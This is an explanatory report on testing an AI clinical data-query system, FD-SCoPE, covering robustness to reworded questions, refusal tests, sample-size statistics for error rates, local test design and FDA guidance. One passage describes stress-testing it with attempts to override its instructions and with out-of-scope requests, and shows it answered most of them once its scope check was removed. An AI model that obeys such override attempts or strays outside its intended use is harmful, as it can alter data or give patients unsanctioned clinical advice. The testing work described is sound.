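Clinicians abbreviate, use brand names and make typing errors. Roy Choudhury and colleagues rewrote questions from their harder set without changing the correct answers, and measured how often FD-SCoPE was still exactly right:

| Change to the question | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in lower case | 300 | 62.0% | 61.7% |
| Brand name for a drug | 86 | 61.6% | 61.6% |
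| Abbreviated disease name | 76 | 59.2% | 60.5% |
| Shorthand for a drug class | 81 | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Typing error in a clinical term | 187 | 61.0% | 55.1% |

Only typing errors made a clear difference, lowering accuracy by 5.9 points. But answers can change even when average accuracy doesn't, because one answer may become wrong while another becomes right. A hospital should therefore also count how many answers changed.

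The researchers then tested FD-SCoPE with 46 prompts, 36 of which it was meant to refuse. Those 36 included 12 requests to alter the data, 10 attempts to override its instructions, 8 requests for clinical advice and 6 requests for data about individual patients. The other 10 were valid questions, included to check whether the system also refused questions it should answer. It refused all 36 and answered all 10 valid questions.

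FD-SCoPE has two safeguards: a scope check that screens each request, and a guard that allows only queries that read data. With the scope check switched off, the guard still prevented every change to the data, and the table's file was identical before and after. But the system answered 35 of the 36 requests it should have declined, including all 8 for clinical advice. The guard does not keep the system within its intended use, so a hospital needs both safeguards and should test each one separately.

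The researchers call this a functional check rather than an estimate of safety in practice, because they wrote the prompts alongside the scope check. They ran each system only once, and no clinician used FD-SCoPE in the study.

### How many cases a claim needs

A test with no errors does not prove that a system makes none. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 - e)^n. The highest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

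```
(1 - e)^n = 0.05
e = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n
```

| Cases, all correct | The true error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 36 | 8.0% |
| 140 | 2.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system that makes a mistake in one case out of 100 would still handle 300 cases without an error about 5% of the time. By the same calculation, FD-SCoPE's 36 correct refusals are compatible with a failure rate of 8%. For its 140 correct answers, Roy Choudhury and colleagues give a confidence interval of 97.3% to 100%, which allows an error rate of up to 2.7%. This upper limit is higher than the one in the table because they used a two-sided interval.

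Each error raises the number of cases a hospital must test to claim an error rate below 1%. It needs 299 cases if there are no errors, 473 if there is one and 628 if there are two.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the questions staff will ask. Asking 75 questions four times each gives 75 cases, not 300, because a system that fails a question once tends to fail it again. Rewording a question doesn't create a new case either. An error rate for one type of question also has to be calculated from cases of that type. If only 30 of 300 correct answers were about groups of patients, the error rate for group questions could still be as high as 9.5%.

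### Building a local test

Published scores can't replace a test on the hospital's own data, since much of the difficulty lies in how each hospital stores its records. A local test could have these parts:

| Part | How to build it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reference queries | Collect real questions from staff and have two analysts separately write a query for each | Wrong tables, codes or logic |
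| Repeated runs | Ask each question four times, in a new session each time | Unstable answers |
| Reworded questions | Add abbreviations, brand names and typing errors | Dependence on exact wording |
| Questions with no answer | Change one condition so that the record no longer supports an answer, as in *EHR-RobustGym* | Invented answers |
| Hidden-error questions | Build each around one known mistake, such as mixed units, as in EPITRAP | Silent errors |
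| Requests to refuse | Ask for changes to data and for anything else outside the system's purpose | Weak safeguards |
| Human grading | Have experts read a sample of programs and answers | Right answers from wrong programs, and misleading text |

The two analysts should not see each other's queries or the system's. If their results differ, the question is probably ambiguous, and the team should clarify it or accept both readings. All runs should use the same data snapshot and the same stated time for "now".

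The hospital should not give the developer the test questions beforehand. In Knorr and colleagues' study, training on similar questions greatly raised a small model's score. A developer who tuned a system to the hospital's questions could get a similar gain that would not carry over to new questions.

Exact matching can mark a reasonable answer wrong. In *EHR-Complex*, one agent had to list the five most commonly ordered drugs and how often doctors prescribed each. It named the first four correctly but left out the counts. Two drugs tied for fifth place, and the agent chose a different one from the reference answer. Graders should read some of the answers that the software marked wrong and some that it marked right.

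Graders should also work independently, and the team should check whether they agree more often than they would by chance. The two reviewers who checked the hardest *EHR-Complex* questions agreed on 93% of them. But each marked about 95% as valid, so they would have agreed on about 91% even if they had assigned labels at random at that rate. The team can also slip programs with known mistakes into the sample to test whether graders can spot errors.

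The team should set its limits before it sees any results. Suppose it will tolerate wrong answers to at most 3% of questions about single patients and 10% of questions about groups. In the test, the system gets 3 of 300 single-patient questions and 90 of 300 group questions wrong. Three errors in 300 are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.6%, so the system passes for single patients. It clearly fails for groups, with 30% wrong. The hospital could accept the system for single-patient questions and either block group questions or require an analyst to check every query for them.

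The team should repeat the test after any change to the model, prompt or code lists, because an update can raise the average score while making answers to one type of question much worse. Roy Choudhury and colleagues gave the FD-SCoPE system simulated corrections from experts, which raised its overall score on new questions from 77.9 to 84.9 out of 100. But on 17 questions about one class of cancer drugs, the score fell from 100 to 5.9, because the system reused a rule it had learned for a related type of question.

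### What the FDA asks a clinician to be able to review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The current version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one from 6 January. It is guidance, so it is not legally binding. It explains when software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a device. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

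1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients, and the required inputs. The software or labelling should also describe in plain language how the method works, what data the developers relied on and how well the method did in validation studies. The output should show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

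Displaying the program is probably not enough to meet this criterion. The guidance does not discuss program code, so this is an inference from its recommendations. Many doctors can't read SQL, and a query does not show how the system performed in validation or which results are missing from the record. For the invented patient, a display like this would come closer:

```
Result:    creatinine rose by 0.40 mg/dL in 36 hours
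Compared:  1.40 (day 3, 20:00) with 1.0 (day 2, 08:00)
Rule:      KDIGO 2012, rise of at least 0.3 within 48 hours
Used:      4 of 4 hospital results, one converted from umol/L
Missing:   urine output
More:      validation results, full program
```

The program is still useful to an analyst who needs more detail. The FDA also warns against overloading the clinician and recommends putting the information that matters most for the decision first.

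Even a clear explanation does not meet the fourth criterion if the decision is urgent, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. The law firm Covington points out in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not explained when a decision counts as "time critical". The guidance does treat alarms for life-threatening conditions such as sepsis as time critical.

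The kidney-injury program may also fail the first criterion. The FDA treats a series of troponin results over 24 hours as a pattern, so software that uses the series to estimate the size of a heart attack is a device. But software that interprets a hospital patient's daily basic metabolic panel, a set of blood tests that includes creatinine, can fall outside the definition. A program that compares creatinine results over 48 hours resembles both examples. A hospital should ask the developer whether the product is a device and why. Software outside the definition may still be inaccurate, so it needs the local test as well.

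The FDA is also considering how to evaluate devices that use generative AI, including language models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance. It had received hundreds of comments by early November (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The consultancy Innolitics summarises the proposed tests in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). They include repeating runs, rewording questions, converting units and checking that the device stays within its intended use. Refusing too often counts as a failure. The tests would apply to the finished product as hospitals will use it, so a good score for the underlying model would not be enough.

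The paper also proposes "shadow deployment", in which the system runs on real cases and records its answers without showing them to the staff treating the patients. A hospital could do this for a few weeks after the local test. The hospital would see how the system handles questions that nobody thought to include in that test, before a wrong answer can affect a patient's care.
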